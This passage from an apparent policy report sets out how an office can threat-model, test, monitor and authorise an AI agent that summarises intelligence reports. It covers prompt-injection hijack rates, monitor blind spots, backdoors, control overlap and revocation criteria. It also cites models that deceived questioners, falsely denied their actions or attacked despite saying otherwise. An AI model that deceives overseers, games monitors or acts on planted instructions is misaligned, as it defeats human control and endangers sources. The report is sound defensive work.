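US officials judge applicants for security clearances against a common set of guidelines. Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial testing as the equivalent for AI models, carried out under the conditions in which the office will use them. For the example agent, testers could copy the installation, fill the copy with invented reports, and include broken tools, vague orders and tasks with no permitted solution.

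Vetting relies partly on what applicants say, but interviewing an AI agent is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. Mythos 5 gave the right answer when questioned and attacked anyway, so testers should score what the agent does.

Huang and colleagues tested a way to screen models with fewer resources. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. The product correlated at 0.84 with how often each model failed in 400 staged cases. A model with strong capabilities can still have a low product if it scores low on evading monitoring. The method could help an office choose between vendors, but the researchers designed both the method and the staged cases used to test it, and they tested older models such as GPT-5.2.

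Testing cannot rule out rare harm. To show with 95% confidence that an agent takes a harmful action in fewer than one task in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a harmful action. At that rate, an agent doing 2,000 tasks a day could still take one harmful action every five days. Covert poor work also takes many tests to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10%, testers would need about 490 independent graded items under each description of the work.

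#### Continuous monitoring

US agencies already monitor what users do on classified networks, and the simplest extension is to monitor agents' accounts too. The monitor should compare each action with the written scope of the task and should not treat the agent's explanation as justification. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

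The Five Eyes agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against the system logs. These checks would help expose a false denial like the one at OpenAI. The monitors should run under accounts that the agent cannot use, and a separate system should raise an alarm if a monitor stops reporting.

The speed of monitoring also matters. AISI's general security monitoring detected the July incident after it happened, and AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. For the example agent, a live monitor could hold a suspicious message for a person to review while the other summaries go out on time.

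#### Grounds for revocation

Pistillo and colleagues recommend that the programme define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. For the example agent, the list could include:

- any attempt to change monitoring, logs or its own permissions;
- any use of credentials that the office did not issue for the task;
- any false statement about its own actions that the logs contradict;
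- any repeated attempt to get round a refused tool call.

Programmes for human staff also try to intervene before a troubled employee does harm. The Five Eyes agencies similarly recommend that the system automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The example agent could lose its mail tool after one warning sign but continue drafting summaries for a person to send.

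After a serious breach, staff should stop the agent, cancel its credentials and preserve its memory and logs. They should also suspend every other agent that runs the same model version with similar access, since each may have the same fault. Suspending them all can halt a whole service, so the office has to decide beforehand who will read the reports or which second model will take over.

Restoring access requires a formal review and a repeat of the tests. Approval should apply to one exact version of the model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's simulated challenges, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Test results for one version are therefore weak evidence of how the next will behave, and a later update could make the behaviour worse again.

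## Ranking threats and testing controls

A finished threat model may describe dozens of paths to harm, and no office can deal with all of them at once. The team ranks them by estimating how much harm each path could do, how often it would succeed, and whether anyone could undo the harm. Tests can then replace some of the estimates with measurements.

### Consequences and reversibility

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for US federal agencies, grades harm on a five-level scale. The lowest level, Very Low, covers negligible effects. The table illustrates the other four with invented cases involving the example agent.

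| NIST level | Harm | Example | Can the office undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | The queue stops for an hour | Yes, by running it again |
| Moderate | Serious | A week of summaries omit the word "unconfirmed" | Partly, because corrections come too late for some decisions |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | A source's name reaches a foreign service | No |
| Very High | Several severe or catastrophic harms | The names of a whole network of sources reach that service | No |

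The scale has no grade for reversibility, so the team should record it in its own column. When two threats have similar scores, the one that would cause irreversible harm should come first, because the office couldn't repair that harm even after learning from it.

The simplest way to rank threats is by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its yearly frequency. On that measure, a loss of 100 units once a century ranks the same as a loss of one unit every year. An office can absorb the small yearly loss but may not survive the large one. NIST warns that an organisation may also be unable to bear several losses at once, or one loss that keeps recurring.

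However, a team that gives rare disasters extra weight could spend its whole budget on them and neglect the errors that mislead readers every week. Catastrophes are easy to imagine, and nobody can measure how often they would happen. A workable compromise is to rank most threats by expected loss and set a maximum frequency for the few losses that the office could never repair. The office should set that maximum before anyone calculates the risk, so that the result cannot influence it.

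### NIST's risk-assessment method

The team prepares the assessment, carries it out, communicates the results and keeps them up to date. To carry out the assessment, the team identifies the sources of threats, the events they could cause, and the weaknesses and conditions that make harm more or less likely. It then judges likelihood and impact and combines them into a level of risk.

Likelihood has two parts: how likely someone is to attempt the attack, or an accident is to happen, and how likely the event is to do harm. NIST combines the two in one lookup table, then uses a second table to combine the result with impact. The second table follows these rules:

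| If the impact is | The level of risk is |
|---|---|
| Very Low | Very Low, whatever the likelihood |
| Low | Low, falling to Very Low if the likelihood is Very Low |
| Moderate | Moderate if the likelihood is Moderate or above, otherwise the same as the likelihood |
| High | High if the likelihood is High or above, Moderate if it is Moderate, and Low if it is anything less |
| Very High | Very High if the likelihood is High or above, then one level lower for each step down in likelihood |

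Suppose the team is almost certain that a foreign service will plant text in reports, but thinks the text is unlikely to cause harm. The first table combines these ratings, Very High and Low, into an overall likelihood of Moderate. If the impact would be Very High, the risk is High. If an assessor judged the harm "highly unlikely" instead, the overall likelihood would be Low and the risk would be Moderate.

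NIST describes these likelihoods as scores based on evidence and judgement, not strict probabilities. Each score should cover a stated period, because an event that is unlikely this month may be likely within five years. Assessors should also write down their reasons, since experts can otherwise score the same facts very differently.

### Weaknesses of colour-coded matrices

Offices often colour such a table green, amber and red and call it a risk matrix. The colours are easy to read but can hide large differences. For accidents, NIST defines Very Low likelihood as less than once in ten years, so an event expected every 11 years gets the same likelihood score as one expected every 10,000 years. If their impact is Very High, both events are rated Low risk, the same rating as a minor fault that happens more than 100 times a year.

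A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example based on a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the second leak higher because each spill is larger, but the first loses 52.5 pounds a week.

Some teams number the levels and multiply them. The numbers only rank the levels, so their product has no clear meaning. On NIST's ten-point scale, Very Low scores 0, so multiplying would give a catastrophe with Very Low likelihood a risk of zero. NIST's lookup table avoids this particular mistake.

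The result also depends on how finely the team divides its threats. Suppose the example agent would leak secrets 1.46 times a year, with Very High impact. On NIST's frequency scale for accidents, that is a Moderate likelihood, which makes the risk High. If the team listed ten equally likely routes to a leak separately, each would cause 0.146 leaks a year, which is a Low likelihood and makes each risk Moderate.

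The same problem arises across offices. If 50 offices each expected 0.146 leaks a year, the department would expect 7.3 a year, although each office would record only about one every seven years. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST publication, describes how to feed the risk registers of individual systems into a risk profile for the whole enterprise.

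Krisper concludes that organisations should avoid matrices altogether and use numerical ranges. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) acknowledges some of the same faults but strongly recommends matrices to AI developers, because they are easy to use and let developers compare different kinds of risk. NIST accepts both approaches, and notes that numbers lose much of their rigour when they conceal subjective judgements. An office can reasonably use a matrix for a first sort, but should estimate frequencies for every threat with a High or Very High impact.

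### A worked calculation

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent reads 2,000 reports a day, and one report in 10,000 contains a hostile instruction to move secrets out of the enclave. The instruction hijacks the agent 2% of the time. An egress control, such as a release filter, fails to stop 10% of the resulting transfers.

- Hostile reports a year: 2,000 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 73
- Expected leaks a year: 73 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.146
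- Chance of at least one leak in a year: 1 − e^(−0.146) ≈ 14%

The last line assumes that leaks happen independently of each other. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Case | Hostile reports a year | Hijack rate | Egress failure | Expected events a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 73 | 2% | 10% | 0.146 leaks | 14% |
| Adaptive attacker | 73 | 20% | 10% | 1.46 leaks | 77% |
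| Adaptive attacker, better egress control | 73 | 20% | 1% | 0.146 leaks | 14% |
| Fixed attacks, ten times rarer | 7.3 | 2% | 10% | 0.0146 leaks | 1.4% |
| Fixed attacks that falsify a summary | 73 | 2% | Does not apply | 1.46 false summaries | 77% |

An adaptive attacker revises the text until it works, which raises the hijack rate tenfold here. An egress control that is ten times as effective cancels that increase. But egress controls do nothing about a false summary, which is the most likely harm in the first scenario.

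The 73 attempts may not be independent either. If a foreign service used the same text in every report, the text might work on the model every time or never. With a 2% chance that it works, the expected number of leaks is still 0.146, but there is a 98% chance of no leaks and a 2% chance of about seven. The office should therefore estimate the chance of a large loss as well as the average loss.

### Guesses and measurements

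| Input | What the office can know |
|---|---|
| 2,000 reports a day | Staff can count them |
| One in 10,000 is hostile | A guess, because nobody can count attacks that went unnoticed |
| 2% hijack rate | Testers can measure it for a chosen set of attacks |
| 20% hijack rate for an adaptive attacker | Testers can show what they achieved, but a better attacker may do more |
| 10% egress failure | Testers can measure it for the kinds of transfer they try |

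The share of reports that are hostile is the hardest to estimate. If one in 10,000 is hostile, staff would have to read about 30,000 reports to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, and a reader could still miss hidden text.

The team can deal with this by giving each input a range and drawing values from those ranges thousands of times. This is Monte Carlo simulation, which Krisper and Huwyler both favour over matrices. Suppose the team is 90% confident in each of these ranges:

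- between one report in 100,000 and one in 1,000 is hostile;
- the hijack rate is between 0.2% and 20%;
- the egress control fails between 3% and 30% of the time.

If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result runs from less than one leak in 200 years to more than four a year. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 28%, twice the first estimate of 14%. Uncertainty raises the chance because inputs worse than estimated can push it from 14% towards 100%, while better ones can lower it by at most 14 points.

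Huwyler aims to express such results as financial losses, which helps a company set aside reserves. An intelligence office can't put a meaningful price on a source's life, so it should report the expected frequency of each level of harm instead.

### What a run of failed attacks can show

If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attacks all fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of attacks succeed, the chance of seeing no success in 300 trials is about 5%. A tester who sees none in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. For a large number of trials n, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so 3,000 trials without a success would support a limit of about 0.1%.

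Even if no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the true hijack rate could still be 1%, which would mean 0.73 hijacks a year if the agent receives 73 hostile reports annually. If six attacks succeeded, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%.

The calculation requires independent trials, and a test often contains fewer of them than it appears to. Suppose 300 attacks consist of ten ideas, each slightly reworded 30 times, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have then run only ten independent trials, and the upper limit is 26%.

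The limit applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same collection as the test attacks. An adaptive attacker doesn't meet that condition, because they discard failed attacks and keep searching. No number of fixed attacks can establish a limit for this kind of attacker, as the published hijack tests showed.

Attackers also change their plans once they encounter a control, which NIST calls threat shifting. They may wait, choose a less protected target, add resources or switch methods. If the office strengthens its egress control, a foreign service might start falsifying summaries instead. The team should therefore rank the threats again after choosing the controls.

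Testers can still learn a lot from adaptive attacks if they report the attackers' effort as well as the result. An official learns more from "Three skilled attackers, with full knowledge of the agent, made 5,000 attempts in ten days and failed" than from a success rate of zero. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. A test report can use the same headings to describe its attackers. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

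Controls outside the model are easier to test. Testers can assume an attacker has already hijacked the model and replace it with a script that makes thousands of forbidden tool calls. They should also run an attack on an unprotected copy of the system, where they know it works. If the test records that attack as a failure, the measurement is faulty.

The office can use a maximum tolerable frequency to work out how much testing it needs. Suppose every leak would expose a source, and the office will accept that at most once in 100 years. The adaptive attacker hijacks the agent 14.6 times a year, so the egress control could fail in no more than 0.07% of those cases. To support that figure, testers would need about 4,400 varied and independent trials without a failure. Keeping sources' names out of the document store would probably be cheaper than testing to that standard.

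### Controls with a shared cause of failure

As the EchoLeak case showed, a team can multiply the failure rates of stacked controls only if the controls fail independently. The general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails when the first has failed)

In the example agent, an AI filter and an AI monitor might use the same model, so the same wording could deceive both. A recipient check and a release filter might read the same wrong label. An attacker who stole one administrator's password might be able to switch off every control.

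Testers can measure the overlap by running the second control on the attacks that beat the first. Suppose each control alone misses 40 of 400 attacks, and 20 of the attacks that beat the first also beat the second. The pair then misses 20 of 400 attacks, or 5%. Against the adaptive attacker, that means an average of 0.73 leaks a year and a 52% chance of at least one. Multiplying the two 10% failure rates would have put that chance at 14%.

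Overlap also affects which controls to buy. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that when risk reductions are uncertain and correlated, funding activities from the top of a priority list conflicts with choosing the combination that reduces risk most.

Suppose an office can afford two of three controls. Filter A misses 10% of attacks, filter B misses 12%, and a fixed recipient list misses 20%. If the office ranked the controls by their individual miss rates, it would choose both filters. But if B uses the same model as A and catches only a tenth of what A misses, the two filters together let 9% of attacks through, while filter A and the recipient list let through only 2% if they fail independently.

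Krisper notes that when car-safety engineers divide a demanding requirement between components, the components must be independent, redundant and diverse. An office can apply the same rule by combining different kinds of control, such as a model trained to resist attacks, access rules in ordinary code, and human review of selected messages.

### From threats to official controls

US agencies choose most of their controls from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access it needs. The catalogue covers both the strength of a mechanism and the level of confidence that it works. A threat record needs to include both, in its control and evidence fields.

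The catalogue covers every kind of information system, so a team still has to decide which controls matter for an AI agent. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), links AI threats to SP 800-53 controls and describes the risk that remains for each threat. It divides a system into its environment, AI platform, models and data, and identifies 100 controls that AI may affect. It also gives assessors interview questions and expected answers.

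For indirect prompt injection, SAFE-AI lists six controls, all on the platform: least privilege, audit review, restrictions on changes, malicious code protection, system monitoring and input validation. It warns that hostile prompts can come from any uncontrolled data source, which limits how well these controls work. Input validation works much better on a form with fixed fields than on an intelligence report.

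SAFE-AI's list of controls for prompt injection leaves out AC-4, information flow enforcement, which is the closest match for designs that track labels and block forbidden transfers. SAFE-AI includes AC-4 under sensitive information disclosure instead. A team that consulted only the prompt injection list could miss one of the most useful controls, so it should follow the whole path from hostile text to leak and combine the controls for each step.

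Starting from a standard baseline can also leave gaps. Fifteen of the 100 controls, including signed components, provenance records and data sanitisation, are not in the low, moderate or high baselines that SAFE-AI shows, so a team has to add them deliberately. If a cloud provider runs the model, the team also has to establish which parts of each control the provider handles and which the office handles.

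SAFE-AI recommends addressing excessive agency by limiting an agent's tools, permissions and autonomy and requiring human approval for all actions. With 2,000 reports a day, approving every action would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. The framework also excludes reliability, so it is little help with an agent that makes mistakes or does poor work without attacking anything.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) partly fills that gap. It covers incidents in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's controls. Two of its ten voluntary practices are monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to offices that deploy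 them.

### NIST's overlays for agents

An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper for a series of AI overlays, covering generative and predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS).

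NIST had not published its control overlays for AI agents by 2 December 2026. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the single-agent and multi-agent versions as proposed use cases. The only draft overlay on the page was an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. An office that claims to follow NIST's agent overlay is therefore mistaken or is using its own draft.

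The planned overlays focus on the secrecy, accuracy and availability of information. They should make agents easier to compare across agencies, but a team will probably still need its own controls for over-persistence, covert poor work and dependence on a supplier. Until the overlays appear, the team can combine SP 800-53 with SAFE-AI and record why it chose each control.

### Controls, tests and remaining gaps

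The table gives one control for each main threat to the example agent. Each code identifies the closest SP 800-53 control, but some matches are loose because the catalogue was not written for agents.

| Threat | Control | Test | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text triggers a tool call | A fixed plan with few permissions (AC-6) | Skilled attackers revise their text for two weeks | A later attacker may find a better method |
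| Hostile text falsifies a summary | Human review of sampled originals (AC-4(9)) | Plant 50 false reports and count those that reviewers catch | Reviewers see only a sample |
| Secrets reach the wrong person | A label check on every recipient (AC-4) | A script sends marked passages to barred recipients | A wrong label passes the check |
| Harmless facts add up to a secret | Limits on combining listed subjects (AC-23) | Analysts try to piece together an invented secret | Nobody has listed every dangerous combination |
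| The vendor learns from protected data | One-way installation (SC-7) | Search everything that leaves for a marked passage | A handwritten fault report may contain a secret |
| Someone substitutes the model | A signed list of hashes, checked at each start (CM-14) | Load an altered file and confirm that the software refuses it | An administrator may swap the model in memory |
| The model has a backdoor | Removal of tools the task does not need (CM-7) | Repeat the main tests with real markings and dates | An unknown trigger may still alter a summary |
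| A tool is malicious | Approved tool versions from checked sources (SR-11) | Offer the agent a tool with a similar name | The approved version may already be malicious |
| The supplier withdraws the model | A second model from another developer (PL-8) | Switch off the main model for a day | One government order may cover both suppliers |
| The agent takes a harmful action by itself | A live monitor that can hold actions (SI-4) | Run a forbidden action on a test copy and time the alarm | Poor work may break no rule |

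Several of these controls, including the fixed plan, the label check and the limits on combining subjects, run in the harness. One flaw in the harness, or one stolen administrator account, could disable all of them. The team should therefore test the harness first and run at least one control, such as the live monitor, on separate software under a different administrator.

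## Review, authorisation and revision

The people who built a threat model will probably miss the same things when they check it as they did when they drew the diagram, so other people review it before the authorising official decides whether the agent may operate. After approval, the office has to keep the threat model up to date for as long as the agent runs.

### What each reviewer checks

| Reviewer | What they check | What they should ask to see |
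|---|---|---|
| Author | Every path has a record, and every record has an owner | The diagram beside a list of the accounts and tools actually installed |
| Independent assessor | The controls exist and work as described | Raw test results, and a few controls working live |
| Red team | Whether skilled attackers can get past the controls | The full design, and a realistic copy to attack |
| Data owner | Whether the agent may hold and combine this data | A sample of real summaries, and a list of everyone who can receive them |
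| Authorising official | Whether the mission justifies the residual risk | The worst irreversible losses, their estimated frequency, and who can stop the agent |

The assessor should not report to the office that wants the agent. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the official negotiating with the company also wrote the risk assessment, and a judge counted this against the department.

An assessor with little time can check one record in full. For example, the record about the restricted programme cites 400 requests from 20 accounts. The assessor could ask how the testers chose those accounts, repeat the request from a twenty-first account, and check that the search service is still the version they tested.

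A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Under section 1507 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon cannot eliminate certain red teams without a certification to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The data owner is the reviewer most likely to notice aggregation, because they know which subjects become sensitive when combined. They should read the finished summaries as well as the list of sources.

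### Defects that should send a model back

The assessor should look for these defects first, since they are quick to find:

- The model names no adversary. "Unauthorised access" could mean a careless analyst or a foreign service, and a control that stops one may not stop the other.
- It has no boundary between the vendor and the enclave, so nobody has examined updates coming in or fault reports going out.
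- It lists controls without tests, or the tests used a different model version.
- Nobody owns the residual risk, or the named owner has no power to switch the agent off.
- It does not state what would end the deployment.

### The US process

#### The Risk Management Framework

US agencies authorise systems under the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which has seven steps.

| Step | What the office does for the example agent |
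|---|---|
| Prepare | Names the responsible officials and lists the types of information the agent will handle |
| Categorise | Rates the harm from a loss of secrecy, accuracy or availability |
| Select | Chooses controls and records the reason for any it leaves out |
| Implement | Builds the controls into the harness, the tools and the network |
| Assess | Gives the system to an assessor, who tests the controls |
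| Authorise | Asks the authorising official to accept or refuse the residual risk |
| Monitor | Watches for changes and reviews the controls at least once a year |

#### The AI tailoring guide

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the framework to AI by splitting a system into two parts. The infrastructure layer, meaning the servers and software that host the model, needs an authorisation to operate. The model doesn't need its own authorisation and goes through a lighter process called Assess Only. The team collects evidence about the model's source, training background, security scans and tests, and adds it to the package for the infrastructure. A security control assessor reviews the whole package and sends it to the authorising official.

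If serious findings remain, the official can refuse authorisation or approve the system with a plan of action and milestones, which is a dated list of weaknesses and how the office will fix them. If steps were skipped, the system can receive only a conditional authorisation. An AI system that exchanges data with systems outside its boundary also needs a written agreement with the owners of those systems, partly so that network defenders do not mistake its activity for an attack. The example agent would need one if other offices own its search service and mail system.

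Under the guide, adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation, although the official can demand one. This rule is better suited to a model that sorts images than to one that controls a mail tool, because an agent's behaviour can change sharply between versions, as it did from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. The official should therefore make retesting of every new version a condition of approval.

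The guide also states that authorising officials are not responsible for model performance, though performance should inform their decision. Nobody could then be responsible for a false summary, because security staff regard it as a performance problem and analysts assume someone approved the agent's accuracy. The threat model should assign that risk to a named person in the analysis office.

The guide offers best practices, not binding policy. Its lists of threats to systems and models in use include data poisoning, reverse engineering, drift and configuration errors, but not planted instructions or an agent that exceeds its task. An office that follows the guide still needs to take agent-specific threats from its own threat model.

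#### The Construct and continuous authorisation

Ten weeks after the guide, the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace what it called "snapshot in time" assessments. It criticised the older framework for static checklists and manual processes. The Construct has five phases:

1. **Design.** The office builds security into the plan. For the example agent, this is the time to decide whether it needs a mail tool.
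2. **Build.** Engineers carry out the design as the system reaches its first working form.
3. **Test.** Testers validate and stress the system before full operation.
4. **Onboard.** Automated monitoring starts when the system is deployed.
5. **Operations.** Dashboards and alerts show threats in real time.

The aim is continuous authorisation, in which an approval stays valid as long as monitoring shows that the risk remains acceptable. The department already had a policy for this, whose requirements include active cyber defence and continuous monitoring, but in July 2025 it had not yet set the criteria for AI systems. The guide is based on the older framework, so an office should ask its authorising official which documents they expect.

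A dashboard can show a missing patch or a changed setting, but not that the example agent has left a ship out of a summary. Continuous authorisation of an agent therefore also needs evidence such as refusal rates, checks of sampled originals and repeated attacks. Suppose testers run 300 stored attacks against a copy of the agent every night. If an update raised the hijack rate from zero to 2%, there would be a 99.8% chance of at least one attack succeeding on the first night, assuming the attacks are independent. These tests would not show how the agent handles new attacks.

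#### The Australian process

Australia's Information Security Manual, published by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), has a similar sequence: define the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system and monitor it. The main difference is who authorises the most sensitive systems. In the US, the authorising official belongs to the defence component that runs the system, whereas in Australia the head of ASD or a delegate authorises Top Secret systems. The Australian arrangement separates the decision from the office that wants the tool, but ASD may know less about what that office loses by waiting.

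In 2023, Britain's Ministry of Defence began replacing one-off accreditation with an approach called Secure by Design. Under this approach, the senior owner of each programme is responsible for its security throughout the programme's life.

### What Congress has required

#### The act for fiscal 2026

Three sections of the act matter most here. Section 1512 requires a policy that addresses prompt injection, model tampering, data leakage and supply chain attacks, among other threats (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). Section 1513 orders a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework's strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*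 (2025) and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) give the dates.

| Section | What the department must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide AI security policy | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on its AI security practices and gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Develop the framework and bind contractors to it | None, but an update was due by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | June 2026 |
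| 1533 | Complete a framework for assessing models | June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess major AI systems | 2028 |

There is little public evidence of what the department has carried out. The section 1512 report goes to two congressional committees, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. A reviewer should ask the department's chief information officer for the section 1512 policy by name.

Binding rules under section 1513 may take years. Congress told the department to build them on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect defence information. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* points out that CMMC began with a provision in the act for fiscal 2020 and took years to finalise. The department has since paused CMMC during its first phase. In July 2026, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal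 Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) told contracting officers to remove or revise CMMC requirements, working with the offices they buy for. Until the section 1513 rules arrive, an office has to put its AI security terms in each contract.

Section 1513 also covers insider threats but describes them as risks "to and by the workforce". An AI agent is not obviously part of a workforce, so the gap that Pistillo and colleagues found in insider programmes could recur here.

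#### The bill for fiscal 2027

A House Armed Services subcommittee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contained a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for approving and deploying models quickly. According to MeriTalk, the Senate's version called for a department-wide ecosystem for AI agents.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on 8 December. Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot of automated tools that check data security in AI systems. Negotiators often drop or rewrite sections, so reviewers should check the final act before relying on earlier drafts.

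### Why one approval is not enough

An approval reflects the agent as it was when testers examined it. Even if nobody changes the code, the agent adds notes to its memory, foreign writers change what it reads, and attackers get better tools, as the tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed.

The tailoring guide calls for a review of controls at least once a year. With annual reviews, a fault that is equally likely to appear on any day would appear, on average, six months before the next review. The example agent would read 365,000 reports in that time.

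When an approval expires on a fixed date, a named person has to review the whole system and decide whether to renew it. Under continuous monitoring alone, an agent could keep running because no single alarm was serious enough to stop it. An office can use both by setting an expiry date and listing the events that reopen the approval early.

| Event | What the team checks again | The agent in the meantime |
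|---|---|---|
| New model version | All stored attacks, refusals and realistic tasks | Stays on the old version |
| New tool | Every path by which hostile text could reach the tool | Runs without the tool |
| New data source | Who can write in it, and what it reveals in combination with other sources | Runs without the source |
| Wider permissions | The worst that a hijacked agent could now do | Keeps its old permissions |
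| Vendor incident | Whether the office runs an affected version, and what the logs show since then | Drafts summaries but cannot send them |
| New class of attack | The attack itself, on a test copy with all controls running | Loses any tool that the attack can misuse |

The office can choose when to add a model, tool, source or permission, but vendor incidents and new attacks come without warning, so someone with the authority to restrict the agent has to be on call. Small changes also add up, so the team should redo the whole analysis after, say, ten of them.

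Department policy limits the time available for the first row of the table. A January 2026 memo set an "AI Model Parity" requirement, which aims to give staff new commercial models within 30 days of their release. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* discusses this requirement alongside the security duties in the 2026 act. Two weeks of red-team attacks would leave 16 days for everything else. The office can prepare by automating its standard tests. If the results are not ready by day 30, it should stay on the old version, even though that version may be easier to hijack.

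### Phased deployment and withdrawal

The example agent could earn its permissions in four stages:

1. It works on a copy of the system with invented reports, while the red team attacks it.
2. It reads real reports and writes drafts that only its testers receive.
3. It sends summaries to one desk, and a person approves each message.
4. It sends summaries by itself to a fixed list of recipients, while a live monitor watches.

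Before each stage begins, the team should set the conditions for moving to the next. In the second stage, staff might check 100 drafts a day for 30 days. At two minutes each, this would take about three hours and 20 minutes a day. If none of the 3,000 drafts contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. At full volume, that could still mean two summaries with serious errors a day.

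Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, head of the Pentagon's cyber defence command, says of agents that defend military networks that "if you don't know what the agent's doing, you're not unleashing an agent" on his network (*Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026). He fears that an agent could change a setting and cut communications to troops in combat, and he suggests that digital twins, which are working copies of a network, could help forecast such effects. Taken literally, his test would exclude every large language model, because nobody can fully explain how one reaches an answer. An office can meet a weaker version by knowing which actions the agent can take and what each would do.

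Withdrawal can follow the same stages in reverse. Staff should rehearse a full shutdown, because cancelling one account may not stop a task that is already running or a second copy on another server.

When an agent is retired, the tailoring guide requires the office to dispose of the model's data, weights, test results and containers (the packages that hold the software). In a cloud service, the office makes stored data unreadable by destroying the encryption keys. If the agent is retired after an incident, investigators must copy what they need before the office disposes of anything.

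### Reporting incidents

#### The 72-hour rule and its proposed successors

US defence contractors must report any cyber incident that affects protected defence information, or the systems that hold it, within 72 hours of discovering the incident. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The Department of Defense says the pause in CMMC does not remove the duty to protect information under the existing contract clause. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* explains that the department renumbered several related clauses in 2026. A contract may therefore cite an old number.

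The rule's time limit starts at discovery, so it does little good if nobody is looking, as the disputed Accenture account suggests. It also does not clearly cover an agent that does poor work or tries a forbidden action and fails.

Two proposals would go further: the Senate bill described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) and the incident programme in the House draft.

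| Rule | Status | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | In force | Defence contractors | Cyber incidents | 72 hours |
| Senate bill | Proposed in October 2026 | AI companies with defence deals of $100 million or more, with some further conditions | National security incidents, such as theft of weights | 72 hours |
| Senate bill | Proposed in October 2026 | The same companies | Serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour | 7 days after finding that the issue is material |
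| House draft | Drafted in May 2026 | The department's own staff and contractors | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | "Prompt" |

The Senate bill would also make companies certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

The House draft has the most useful definition of an incident for agents. It covers any event in which the system causes unintended harm, works outside its approved limits, or materially degrades the mission, as well as near misses that could have caused significant harm. An office can adopt this definition in its own contracts now. The draft would also protect people who report incidents in good faith. For the most serious cases, it would require proof that any fixes are in place before the system continues in operational use.

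#### From incident to threat model

Suppose the example agent sends a source's name to the wrong desk. The team first checks whether that path was already recorded. If it was, the control failed, and the old test results no longer count as evidence. If it wasn't, the team adds the path and finds out why the method missed it. Perhaps the diagram left out a mailing list, in which case other lists may be missing too.

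The incident also tests the team's estimates. In the worked calculation, the office expected 0.146 leaks a year. If that figure were right, the chance of a leak in the first month would be about 1.2%, so a leak that early suggests one of the inputs was too optimistic. The team should recalculate before it restores the agent's access, and it should warn every office that runs the same model or harness.

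### Paperwork and delay

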